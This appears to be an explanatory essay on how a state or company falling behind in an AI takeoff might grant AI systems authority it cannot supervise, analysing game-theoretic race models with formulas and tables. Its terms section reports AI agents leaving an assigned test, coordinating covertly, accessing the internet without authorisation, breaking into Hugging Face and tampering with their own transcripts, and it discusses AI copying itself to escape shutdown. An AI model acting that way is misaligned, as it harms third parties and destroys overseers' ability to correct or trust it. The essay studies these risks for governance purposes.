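# How a state that falls behind in an AI takeoff could cause the loss of human control

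## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

One argument about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) concerns a state that is falling behind a rival in AI development. If AI systems begin to speed up AI research itself, a rival's lead of a few months could come to look permanent. The government that is behind would have few good options. It could give its own AI systems more work and authority than it can supervise, because supervision takes time and it has little to spare. If some of those systems pursue goals that nobody intended, the government may lose the ability to correct them. If nobody can contain the damage, people everywhere may lose their say over what happens next. Much the same reasoning applies to a company that is behind its competitors.

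Parts of the argument are several years old. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) imagines military leaders who believe that holding back on AI weapons means a 99 percent chance of losing a war, and who therefore accept a 10 percent chance of human extinction. Both numbers are illustrative. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) comes closest to stating the full argument. It argues that a race pushes its participants to neglect safety, that the most reckless may finish first, and that humanity as a whole could lose. But it covers the race in general, so the case about the trailing state also has to draw on several other works.

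### The five premises

In steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. A takeoff, meaning a period of very fast AI-driven progress in AI, makes finishing second very costly, or makes it look so.
2. A trailing actor that is close enough to matter will then accept risks it would otherwise refuse.
3. Those risks include giving AI systems work and authority that people cannot check or take back.
4. Some of these systems will be misaligned and will use that authority against human wishes.
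5. The loss will spread beyond that state, and nobody will be able to reverse it.

The words "close enough to matter" exclude most of the world, because a state with no advanced AI and no way to get any has nothing dangerous to deploy. Formal models of races can describe precisely how the remaining states trade safety for speed, but the third premise also requires an explanation of why anyone would give up authority as well as caution. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI systems are faster than human operators and perhaps cheaper, so a commander who declines to use them may appear irresponsible. As commanders adopt them, operations become too complex for anyone to oversee. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) hypothesizes that wars between smaller powers also make states more likely to deploy misaligned systems and to give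 them risky powers, in conditions where people struggle to notice and fix the problem. The paper acknowledges that it has less evidence for these mechanisms than for its claims about escalation or terrorism.

All five premises have to hold in the same episode, and any of them could fail. Rivals might copy the leader's advances quickly enough that being second is only a small disadvantage. A frightened government may still refuse to give an AI system unchecked authority, a system with wide authority may use it well, and a failure in one country may stay there. The premises are related, however. Pressure to move quickly leads a government both to skip human approval and to cut short the tests that might have exposed a misaligned system, so a state that hands over unchecked authority is also more likely to hand it to a misaligned system.

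### Terms

A takeoff is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that capabilities rise far faster than before. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a possible takeoff in which, about a year and a half after AI has taken over all AI research and development (R&D), a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. They call this an "intelligence explosion". In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reserve that phrase for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that speeds up without any growth in human labour or computing power.

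The gap is how far the trailing actor is behind, and it matters a good deal whether one measures it in months or in capability. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time of AI capabilities at roughly four months. At that rate, a state four months behind has systems half as capable as the leader's, on whatever measure gave the doubling time. If a takeoff makes the leader ten times as fast and the trailing state follows the same path four months later, the gap is still four months. But the leader goes through ten doublings in that time, which puts its systems about a thousand times ahead on the same measure. The trailing government can therefore have good reason to think it is losing even when it is no further behind in months.

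A misaligned system is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. It need not be hostile or conscious. In July 2026 the American company OpenAI set roughly 1,200 AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) to work on cybersecurity tests, each in isolation from the others. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents went outside this task. They coordinated over a makeshift message board and got onto the internet without authorisation. They also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information, and tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

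Loss of control means that the people responsible for an AI system can no longer correct it, limit it or shut it down. For example, a group of agents might copy itself onto outside computers and keep running after the developer switches off its own machines. Writers disagree about how much the term covers. Pistillo and colleagues include temporary losses, and call an event "bounded" if people can still contain it, even at great cost. They classify the incidents of 2026 as bounded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear path to regaining it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues judged in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose such a risk. They made that judgement before the Hugging Face break-in, but an event that people could still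 contain would not meet their definition anyway.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on every rival. The usual example is a state whose AI can find and destroy an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, so that the enemy can no longer rely on the threat of nuclear retaliation to deter an attack. Whether AI could do this is disputed. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures would defeat even a system far more intelligent than people. The argument about trailing states may still hold if such an advantage is impossible, as long as those states fear that a rival will gain it.

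### Disempowerment, and three things it is not

Disempowerment is humanity's lasting loss of the ability to steer its own future, whether or not people die. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) describes an undramatic way this might happen. If AI does nearly all productive work, a government can live off taxes on AI, much as some states live off oil. It no longer needs its citizens' labour or support, so it has less and less reason to respond to them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises the work of the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes three mechanisms. AI systems may exercise power over people (domination), undermine people's power to get what they want (incapacitation), or play the key role in determining humanity's future (disenfranchisement).

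All of these differ from extinction because people could survive them. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think that if AI disempowers humanity in pursuit of its own goals, everyone will probably die. The five premises do not depend on this further prediction. Extinction could also happen without any AI being in control, for instance through an engineered pandemic.

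Conquest by a rival state is different again, because some people still decide what happens, and they or their successors can change course. Rendall and colleagues draw the contrast in the language of international relations. A state with a decisive advantage could make itself ruler of a world that has had none, but an AI that escaped human control might become the ruler instead. A government facing defeat may see the two outcomes as about equally bad. Rendall and colleagues quote a passage in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to lag behind.

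Finally, loss of control differs from a coup in which a few people use obedient AI to seize power. A would-be dictator who replaces soldiers and officials with AI needs it to obey, so this kind of coup works only if humans still control the AI. Chan and colleagues therefore treat the erosion of checks on power as a separate danger from the loss of human oversight. A remedy for one may do little for the other. When Barnett and Scher rated possible strategies, they gave an internationally coordinated halt to advanced AI development a low risk of loss of control but a medium risk of locking in a bad regime. They rated a race by the US government to dominate AI as high on both risks. A coup could still make disempowerment easier later, because rulers who no longer need anyone's cooperation can hand authority to AI systems with nobody in a position to object.

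### Deploying from behind, and overtaking

A trailing state that never catches up could still put AI in charge of weapons, cyber operations or research to make up for weakness elsewhere. An AI system in such a role can do great harm even if it is not the most capable in the world. Rendall and colleagues observe that automated nuclear decision-making might appeal to weaker states in this position, and they point to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions.

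Alternatively, the trailing actor cuts corners on safety, overtakes the leader, and then leads the takeoff with systems it has not made safe. This depends on the claim that unsafe development is faster, which has some support. In a report cited by Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, says that sessions with Claude spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for human input. If a task takes 100 hours, 80 of them waiting, then halving the waiting cuts the task to 60 hours and makes it about 1.7 times as fast. Removing the other 40 hours of waiting cuts it to 20 hours, which is three times as fast again. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. When a company removes human steps of equal length, each removal speeds up the work by a larger factor than the one before. The 80 percent figure probably overstates what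 a laboratory would gain, because an idle session causes little delay when the person is busy with another one. But a trailing actor short of chips or researchers could still try to gain speed by removing human steps.

The argument's weak point differs between these two cases. If a state deploys while it is still behind, its more advanced rival may be able to contain any AI that escapes, so the claim that the loss of control would spread to everyone needs the most defence. If the state has overtaken its rival, it has the most capable systems in the world and no stronger party can step in. The main claim to defend is then that cutting corners could speed up the state's development enough for it to overtake.

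In either case, an actor only has to believe that it is behind. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two states can look at the same evidence and each conclude that it is behind. A state that wrongly believes this has the same motive to cut corners as one that really is behind, and it may be more dangerous, because the systems it releases from supervision are more capable than it thinks. By contrast, a government that is behind but regards superintelligent AI as science fiction feels no pressure to race. Each government's beliefs about the gap between the United States and China therefore affect how it acts, whatever the gap's true size. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is currently racing to superintelligence, but they think it may feel compelled to if the American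 account of a race takes hold.

### How much of AI research AI already does

By November 2026, according to Pistillo and colleagues, Claude was writing more than 90 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every human workday. The share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads", with only high-level human supervision, rose from about 1 percent early in the year to 26 percent in August. People still set the broad research directions and make the consequential release decisions. These figures come from the companies themselves, and such evidence can be weak. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it concluded that the report's survey of how staff use the models provided little evidence about the level of risk. A later METR assessment,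 which Pistillo and colleagues cite, found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that its internal AI systems were likely contributing.

Whether this loop can sustain itself is a separate question, and Cunningham and colleagues try to measure it. Let A be algorithmic efficiency (how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given capability), Ȧ the rate at which A improves, and C the capability of AI systems. Write ε(x, y) for the percentage change in x when y rises by 1 percent. Progress accelerates without extra people or chips if

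ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1.

The first term measures the effect of past discoveries on new ones, which has historically been below 1 because ideas get harder to find. The product measures the new route, in which better algorithms improve AI, which then finds better algorithms. If the sum stays below 1, progress slows once the number of people and chips stops growing. For the sum to reach 1, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many AI benchmarks on one scale, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. They roughly estimate that the increase per point has been around 9 percent since the launch of coding agents, and is rising.

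Chan and colleagues consider a later stage, when AI does all of the research. They use estimates of the "returns to research effort", where any value above 1 means that progress accelerates. The central estimates for three areas of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9. This is compatible with the 9 percent figure, because the feedback loop can be too weak for a takeoff while people still do part of the research but strong enough once AI does all of it. The largest doubt is whether experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow. The evidence is mixed, but if they do, better software alone could not produce a takeoff. Training runs can last three months or more, which may also limit the pace of progress.

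Nobody has yet observed a self-sustaining loop, and the best available estimate is that the current loop is too weak to sustain itself. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI companies expect AI to be developing its own successors without human involvement sometime between 2027 and 2028. A government that believes this forecast has reason to make its decisions on that schedule, before anyone can tell whether the takeoff is real.

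## When a trailing actor will risk a shared disaster

The argument's second premise is that a trailing actor close enough to the leader to affect the outcome will accept risks it would otherwise refuse. How much risk it will accept depends mostly on how bad it thinks defeat would be compared with disaster, and a short calculation can make this relationship precise.

### A single gamble

Suppose a state is behind in a race for a powerful AI system. Winning is worth 0 to the state, and a shared disaster, such as an AI system that escapes control and does harm everywhere, is worth −1 to everyone. If the rival wins, the state's payoff is −e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. An enmity of 0 means the rival's victory is harmless to the state, and 1 means it is as bad as a shared disaster. A state with an enmity of 0.6 would therefore be indifferent between certain defeat and a gamble with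 a 60 percent chance of disaster and a 40 percent chance of victory.

Assume for now that waiting means certain defeat. The state can instead deploy a system it does not fully understand. This brings victory with probability w and disaster with probability d. Otherwise nothing changes and the rival wins anyway. The gamble is worth −d − (1 − w − d)e on average, which is better than −e when

e(w + d) > d, or equivalently d/w < e/(1 − e).

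With a 10 percent chance of winning, a state with an enmity of 0.3 will accept a risk of disaster of up to about 4 percent. At 0.6 the limit is 15 percent, and at 0.9 it is 90 percent, where victory and disaster are the only possible outcomes. The limit rises steeply because, for a state with high enmity, disaster is only a little worse than losing the race.

The rule so far assumes that the leader is perfectly safe. If the leader instead has a chance r of causing the disaster itself, the expected loss from waiting is r + (1 − r)e, which replaces e in the rule. At e = 0.6 and r = 0.2, this is 0.68, and the risk the trailing state will accept for a 10 percent chance of winning rises from 15 percent to about 21 percent. Even a state that did not mind losing (e = 0) would accept a 2.5 percent risk for the chance to win before the leader caused the disaster. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks,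 Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes the same predicament, in which a rival with a powerful AI threatens other states' survival whether it keeps control of the AI or loses it.

Suppose the trailing state thinks its own system would be as dangerous as the leader's, so that whoever finishes first has the same chance r of causing a disaster. Then the gamble is worth taking however large r is, as long as the state minds losing at all. In this calculation, a general belief that the technology is dangerous does not restrain a trailing state. The state has reason to hold back if it believes that it would handle the technology worse than the leader would, or that winning would not stop the leader's project from going wrong as well.

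The assumption that waiting is hopeless also matters a great deal. If a state that waits still has a chance k of catching up and winning safely, its expected loss from waiting is only (1 − k)e. The table shows the largest risk of disaster that a trailing state will accept for a 10 percent chance of winning under each of these assumptions.

| Enmity | Waiting means certain defeat | Leader has a 20% chance of causing the disaster | Waiting gives a 25% chance of winning safely |
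| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 4% | 8% | 3% |
| 0.6 | 15% | 21% | 8% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 90% | 21% |

In the bottom row, the highest risk of disaster that the trailing state will accept falls from 90 percent to 21 percent if it has a 25 percent chance of catching up. So a government that dreads its rival's victory can still be fairly careful if it thinks it has time to catch up.

### A race with three levels of knowledge

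In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which they describe as a preliminary draft, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model this kind of gamble in a race over many periods. The paper covers risky military technology in general, with AI as the main example. The disasters they consider include accidental nuclear war and terrorists acquiring weapons of mass destruction. A loss of control that harms everyone would enter the model in the same way.

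Two states compete to be the first to deploy a technology that gives the winner a decisive strategic advantage. Each has a knowledge level from 1 to 3, which the other can see. At the end of each period, a state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up one level.

In each period, both states choose at the same time whether to deploy and, if so, which version of the technology. A state at level 2 can deploy a level-2 version, the most capable it can build, or a level-1 version, which is weaker but better understood. Stafford and colleagues call these full and partial implementation. A state at level 1 has only a level-1 version, so anything it deploys is at the limit of its knowledge. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can neither fail nor cause a disaster.

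Below level 3, a deployment can lead to victory, cause a disaster or have no effect. Full implementation causes a disaster with probability δ0, and partial implementation does so with a smaller probability, δ1. The chance that nothing happens is σ1 for a level-1 version and σ2 for a level-2 version. σ2 is smaller because more capable versions work more often. If both states deploy, the one with the more capable version goes first, or a coin toss decides the order if the versions are equally capable. If nothing decisive happens in a period, the race continues.

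In an example using numbers from the paper's charts, a state with more knowledge is more likely to win and less likely to cause a disaster. The example assumes that a level-1 version does nothing half the time, that partial implementation carries a 5 percent risk, and that full implementation carries a 15 percent risk. A trailing state at level 1 that deploys then wins 35 percent of the time and causes a disaster 15 percent of the time, while a state at level 2 that deploys something equally capable wins 45 percent of the time and causes a disaster 5 percent of the time.

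As in the single gamble, a state gets 0 for winning and −e for losing, and both get −1 in a disaster. Stafford and colleagues require e to be below 1, so that both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster. They then look for equilibria, which are pairs of plans in which neither state could do better by changing only its own. They consider only plans that depend on the current levels of knowledge and that both states would follow in the same position. When several equilibria exist, as is often the case, they report the one with the lowest risk of disaster. Their results therefore describe the best case, and real rivals could easily settle into a worse equilibrium.

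### Why the capable laggard is the dangerous one

According to the abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state avoids cutting corners on safety unless it catches up. If the rivals are highly hostile and the trailing state is closer to the leader, it does cut corners, and catching up then lowers the shared risk.

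The exact version, Proposition 2, turns on the product e(1 − σ1). The quantity 1 − σ1 is the chance that an attempt with a level-1 version settles the race, whether by victory or by disaster. Stafford and colleagues call it low-tech performance. They assume that partial implementation risk is low, that full implementation risk is intermediate, and that progress is either slow enough or fast enough. Under those conditions there is a threshold τ such that:

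- if e(1 − σ1) is 2δ1 or less, nobody deploys before reaching level 3, and the risk of disaster is zero;
- if e(1 − σ1) is above 2δ1 but no higher than τ, disaster is more likely when the states are tied at level 2 than when one of them trails at level 1;
- if e(1 − σ1) is above τ, disaster is more likely when one of them trails.

In the single gamble, the chance that an attempt settles the race is w + d, so e(1 − σ1) is the left-hand side of the rule e(w + d) > d. In both cases, a state will act only if this product exceeds some measure of danger. The 2 in 2δ1 arises because two tied states that both wait for level 3 each have an even chance of getting there first, so each loses only half of e by waiting. Partial implementation is then worthwhile when ½e(1 − σ1) > δ1, which is the same as e(1 − σ1) > 2δ1.

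In one case within the range that Stafford and colleagues chart, partial implementation carries a 1 percent risk of disaster, full implementation carries an 11 percent risk, and a level-1 attempt settles the race 12.5 percent of the time. No state takes any risk until enmity passes 0.16. Above that, tied states begin to deploy the version they understand well, while a trailing state still holds back. By the rule for the single gamble, the trailing state deploys only when enmity reaches about 0.88, because its attempt leads to disaster 11 percent of the time and victory only 1.5 percent. If it does deploy, it creates a much larger risk of disaster than tied states ever would.

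A trailing state is less willing to wait than a tied one because it has more to lose by waiting. If progress is slow and nobody deploys early, a state one level behind reaches level 3 first about a quarter of the time, since it has to win two coin tosses in a row. It therefore expects to lose about three quarters of e by waiting, while a tied state expects to lose half. Deploying early is also more dangerous for a trailing state, since it has no version that it understands well. If it catches up, it can get the same capability at the lower risk δ1, and it has a better chance of winning if it waits.

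A state with almost no hope of winning will accept little risk because it has almost nothing to gain. With a 1 percent chance of winning and an enmity of 0.6, it will accept at most a 1.5 percent risk of disaster, and a hastily deployed system could easily be more dangerous than that. Low enmity also makes a state less willing to take risks. Stafford and colleagues think Britain would be unlikely to trade safety for speed to beat the United States to a new weapon, whereas Russia might. In their model, raising enmity never makes the outcome safer, and few other quantities have an effect that always runs in one direction.

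The leader may respond to a desperate rival by taking more risk itself. If it expects the trailing state to deploy something dangerous, it can give that state less time to do so by winning sooner, even with a system it has not yet learned to control. Stafford and colleagues compare this to the incentive for a preventive attack.

In some models, a state with no hope of winning does not give up. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two states that each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing. A catastrophe follows 15 percent of the time if the winner raced, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and never if the winner paused. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W and a catastrophe −C. Rescaled, these payoffs match those used above, with e = W/(1 + C).

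If the leader pauses and there is little uncertainty about the technology, Roussel and colleagues' formulas imply that a state level with the leader will race if e is above about 0.39. A state hopelessly far behind will race if e is above only about 0.19, so falling further behind makes a state more willing to risk a disaster. They call it "Subversion" when the leader fears a catastrophe and is confident enough to pause, but the trailing state races to overtake it.

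The two models give different results because they differ on when a disaster can happen. In Stafford and colleagues' model, deploying a dangerous system can cause a disaster even if the system had little chance of winning. In Roussel and colleagues' model, only the winner's recklessness matters, so a state that will probably lose will also probably do no harm, and it risks very little by gambling. In their model, a trailing state that would win 5 percent of the time if both paused can raise this to about 19 percent by racing, with about a 3 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If its chance of winning would have been 0.1 percent, racing raises it to about 0.4 percent, and the chance of catastrophe is below 0.1 percent.

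In both models, therefore, a state that is very far behind poses little danger, either because it gives up or because its attempts have no effect. This conclusion would not hold if an AI system well behind the frontier could cause a disaster and the state's government deployed it anyway, for instance because it overestimated its chances.

### When a safer technology makes the race more dangerous

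Stafford and colleagues also find that making the technology safer can raise the overall chance of disaster, because actors tend to use a dangerous technology more boldly once it is somewhat safer. This tendency is called risk compensation.

In their example, one state starts at level 2 and the other at level 1, with an enmity of 0.3. As before, a level-1 version settles the race half the time, and partial implementation carries a 5 percent risk. A level-2 version settles it 95 percent of the time, and each state has a 25 percent chance per period of moving up a level. They then vary the risk of full implementation.

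If that risk is below about 17 percent, both states always deploy the most capable version they have. Between about 17 and 20 percent, an equilibrium exists in which the trailing state holds back and the leader deploys only the version it understands well, though both would still deploy fully if they were tied. Above about 20 percent, neither deploys while one is behind, and tied states choose only partial implementation.

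With these values, the model shows that the switches have a large effect on the chance that the race ends in disaster. That chance is about 18 percent when the risk of full implementation is just below the 17 percent threshold, and about 9 percent when it is just above. At the next threshold, the chance of disaster drops from about 10 percent to about 4. So if safety researchers cut the risk of full implementation from 22 percent to 16, the chance of disaster would rise from about 4 percent to about 17. Even if they cut that risk to 5 percent, the lowest value the example allows, the chance of disaster would still be about 5 percent, slightly higher than before they began.

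The rule for the single gamble approximately predicts the level of risk at which the trailing state stops gambling. With e = 0.3 and an attempt that settles the race half the time, e(w + d) is 0.15, so the state should hold back once the risk of disaster passes 15 percent. In the full model, the limit is about 17 percent. The leader's chance of causing a disaster makes the trailing state somewhat more willing to gamble than the simple rule implies, while the chance of catching up makes it more willing to wait.

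In Proposition 1, Stafford and colleagues prove the general result for two states tied at level 2. If low-tech performance is in a middle range and partial implementation risk is low enough, the chance of disaster rises with full implementation risk up to a threshold, where it drops to a lower level and then stays constant. For a race with one state behind, they rely on numerical calculations over a wide range of values.

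At a high enmity of 0.6, full implementation has to be riskier before either state becomes cautious. If states are so hostile that they would deploy their most dangerous version regardless, making that version safer reduces the risk. The perverse effect occurs only when a state is close to holding back, which better describes a moderately worried government than a desperate one.

### Changing the assumptions

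In one of three variations that Stafford and colleagues try, a disaster harms only the state that causes it. Neither state then needs to act first to prevent the other's mistake, but both propositions still hold, because the wish to avoid losing is enough to make states take risks. A state trailing in AI may therefore gamble even if it expects a disaster to harm only itself.

In another variation, level 3 is no longer perfectly safe, so actors have less reason to wait for it. The results are largely similar. When enmity and low-tech performance are both high, a large gap is still more dangerous than a small gap or a tie. The assumption of a safe final level probably fits advanced AI least well, so it helps that the main pattern does not depend on it.

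Both propositions still hold with three or more states, but the safest arrangement varies. With three states, one leader and two trailing states is the safest arrangement when enmity or low-tech performance is fairly low, and a three-way tie is safest when both are high. For values in between, two leaders and one trailing state can be safer than either.

The model is still simplified in several ways. If a state gets its turn, its attempt has the same chance of settling the race however far ahead its rival is, and a state can win from behind. Both states learn at the same fixed speed and cannot learn faster by spending more. Knowledge comes in whole levels, so the model compares a tie with a one-level gap and cannot show the exact gap at which recklessness begins. Stafford and colleagues also warn against generalizing too far from the results. They see the model as a way to identify dangerous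 moments in a race, and they point out that competition itself creates the risk. In other race models, the danger comes from a close race instead.

### What a takeoff adds

In a takeoff, a trailing state's chance of catching up shrinks while it waits. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists the widening capability gap among the dangers of using AI to improve AI, because a wider gap makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

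If AI progress accelerates, the capability gap could grow even when a rival stays the same number of months behind. As an invented example, suppose the leader's AI doubles in capability in four months, and each later doubling takes 20 percent less time than the one before. A rival follows the same path four months later. When the leader completes its first doubling, its systems are twice as capable as the rival's. They are about 4.4 times as capable at the fifth doubling, after a little more than 13 months, and about 11 times as capable at the eighth, less than 17 months in.

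A fixed delay leaves a rival further behind when growth is faster. Let A be capability and Ȧ the rate at which it rises. In ordinary exponential growth, Ȧ = kA, so capability grows by the same percentage every month, and the ratio between the leader's capability and that of a rival four months behind stays constant. If growth is faster than exponential, the monthly percentage rises and the ratio widens. The usual equation for such growth is Ȧ = kAʳ with r above 1 (r here is an exponent, not the leader's risk), under which capability becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in this way. With Ȧ = A log A, for example, capability stays finite at every date, but the ratio still widens.

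The growth in this illustration cannot continue indefinitely, because its doubling times add up to 20 months, by which point the leader would have doubled its capability infinitely many times. Ord argues that growth towards such a limit requires the generation time, the time one trip around the feedback loop takes, to shrink rapidly towards zero. Once it can shrink no further, faster-than-exponential growth would probably end, and the capability gap caused by a fixed delay would stop widening. If doublings settled at one a month, a rival four months behind would stay four doublings behind, a factor of 16.

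The other doubtful assumption is that the rival has to repeat every step by itself. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, an online essay about decisive strategic advantage, describes a hypothetical leading project that makes only 10 percent of its discoveries in-house and gets the other 90 percent from public work that its rivals can also use. As general progress speeds up, the project's lead shrinks dramatically when measured in months, even though it grows slightly when measured in ideas. Whether the gap widens therefore depends on how much of the leader's progress stays secret.

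If the gap does widen, three changes make the single gamble more attractive. A state that waits has less hope of catching up, so k falls. If the winner takes everything, e is higher. The leader may also look more dangerous. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely quickly, and that the risk of losing control is greatest in that case. A trailing state that fears a decisive advantage should therefore also expect a high r.

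However, the trailing state's chance of winning by gambling also falls as the leader pulls away. At an enmity of 0.6, a state with a 20 percent chance of winning will accept a 30 percent risk of disaster. If its chance drops to 5 percent, it will accept only a 7.5 percent risk. A system with a 10 percent risk of disaster would be worth deploying early in the takeoff but not later. This gives the government a reason to gamble early, while it still has a real chance of winning. Stafford and colleagues expect something similar in a race that ends when one side falls too far behind, though they did not model one. They expect corner-cutting to peak around the point where the trailing side is about to drop out.

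Whether the trailing state then accepts less risk depends on whether its chance of winning falls faster than its enmity rises. If enmity rises from 0.6 to 0.9 while its chance of winning falls from 20 percent to 5, it will accept a 45 percent risk of disaster, more than it accepted at the start. None of these models shows which outcome is more likely, because each treats enmity as fixed.

### "Better dead than Red"

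Stafford and colleagues assume that e is below 1 because they think leaders would rather live under a rival's hegemony than see both countries annihilated. The Cold War slogan that Hendrycks and colleagues recall implies that annihilation is preferable to a rival's rule.

Taken literally, the slogan has extreme consequences. At e = 1, the condition e(w + d) > d holds for any w above zero, so a state would accept any risk of disaster for the slightest chance of victory. Above 1, it would rather cause the disaster deliberately than lose, so even a state with no chance of winning would prefer to deploy, just as a capable one would. The model's reassuring results about states that are far behind therefore depend on e being below 1.

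But officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control, as Hendrycks and colleagues fear, without believing anything so extreme. Under the rule e(w + d) > d, a state will accept a risk of disaster d if its enmity e is above d/(w + d). If the risk of disaster and the chance of winning are both 10 percent, enmity must be above 0.5. If the chance of winning is 50 percent instead, enmity only has to be above about 0.17. A government could then think disaster almost six times as bad as defeat and still take the one-in-ten risk.

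They contrast this with the first test of an atomic bomb, which some scientists feared might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million. With a 10 percent chance of winning, that corresponds to an enmity of about 0.00003. Hendrycks and colleagues say he set it after the defeat of Nazi Germany, when the rival that had prompted the project was gone and there was little to lose by being cautious. But Stafford and colleagues trace the physicists' worry to the summer of 1942, when the race with Germany still seemed real. If Compton set his threshold then, it would show that people under intense competitive pressure can insist on a tiny risk. Even so, a head of government may not choose the same threshold as a scientist assessing a physics calculation.

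The value of e also depends on whose payoffs count. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that treating a country as one rational actor hides the strategic interactions within it. They give the example of an American administration that wants to stay in power and faces an election every four years, so it may favour short-term decisions over the country's long-term interest. A leader who expects to lose office, liberty or life after a defeat may find defeat as bad as a disaster, even if most citizens would not. For that leader, who makes the decision, e could be close to 1 while it is much lower for the country.

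Governments can also be wrong about d. Rendall and colleagues warn that complacency may lead them to underestimate the danger of an AI that escapes control. This is most worrying when a government believes in the prize but not the danger. With a 10 percent chance of winning and an enmity of 0.6, it will deploy a system if it thinks the risk of disaster is below 15 percent. If it underestimates the risk by a factor of three, it could deploy a system with a true risk of nearly 45 percent.

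Errors like this matter more when there are several trailing actors. Rendall and colleagues point out that even actors who are trying to be responsible will disagree about what is safe, and that the least cautious of them may decide the outcome for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Suppose three states could each deploy a system with a true risk of 25 percent, and each would refuse if it thought the risk was above 15 percent. If their experts put the risk at 40, 25 and 10 percent, two states will hold back but the third will deploy the system, even though the average estimate is correct.

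## Why a trailing actor might hold back

A state that is behind in AI can still have good reasons not to gamble. It may be too far behind to gain anything by gambling, or it may be able to lower the danger for everyone, including itself, by stopping. In some race models, the leader takes the risks because a rival is close behind. These results all count against the premise that trailing actors accept risks they would otherwise refuse, but they rest on assumptions that might not hold in a takeoff.

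### When the leader cuts the corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI then works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 for winning safely, 0 for a disaster and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is its enmity. These payoffs are those of the single gamble with 1 added to each, which changes no decision.

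The maximum μ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. A team can overtake almost anyone by dropping its precautions when μ is small, but most gaps are too wide to close that way when μ is large.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and let Δ be the gap in capability between the top team and the runner-up. If the top team chooses safety s, the runner-up can beat it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth at most s − Δ to the runner-up, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore lets the top team win if

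(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, or equivalently s ≤ Δ/e.

So the top team sets its safety at Δ/e, the gap divided by the enmity, or at 1 if the gap is larger than e. This means it takes more risk when the race is closer. With an enmity of 0.6, the leader is completely safe if the gap is 0.6 or more, but its AI causes a disaster half the time at a gap of 0.3 and 90 percent of the time at a gap of 0.06.

If each of n teams knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the biggest risks, because a team that will probably lose anyway has little to lose by making its own victory more dangerous. The strongest team still wins, however, so this recklessness matters mainly when every team is weak. If nobody knows any capability, including their own, all teams choose the same safety level, μ/(en), again up to 1. At an enmity of 0.6, the formulas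 give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, μ = 1 | 17% | 58% | 48% |
| Five teams, μ = 1 | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Two teams, μ = 3 | 0% | 9% | 19% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, a result Armstrong and colleagues describe as surprising. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds a similar effect of adding competitors in a model where firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed.

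If the race is dangerous because the teams are close, a takeoff that widens the capability gap could make it safer, since the leader would no longer have to cut corners to stay ahead. This is a serious objection, but the trailing team can still make the race more dangerous. In the example with a gap of 0.3, the leader settles for 50 percent safety because, if it were any safer, the trailing team would gain by overtaking it with a system that had nearly an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster. The trailing team is willing to take more risk than the leader, and it does no direct damage only because it loses.

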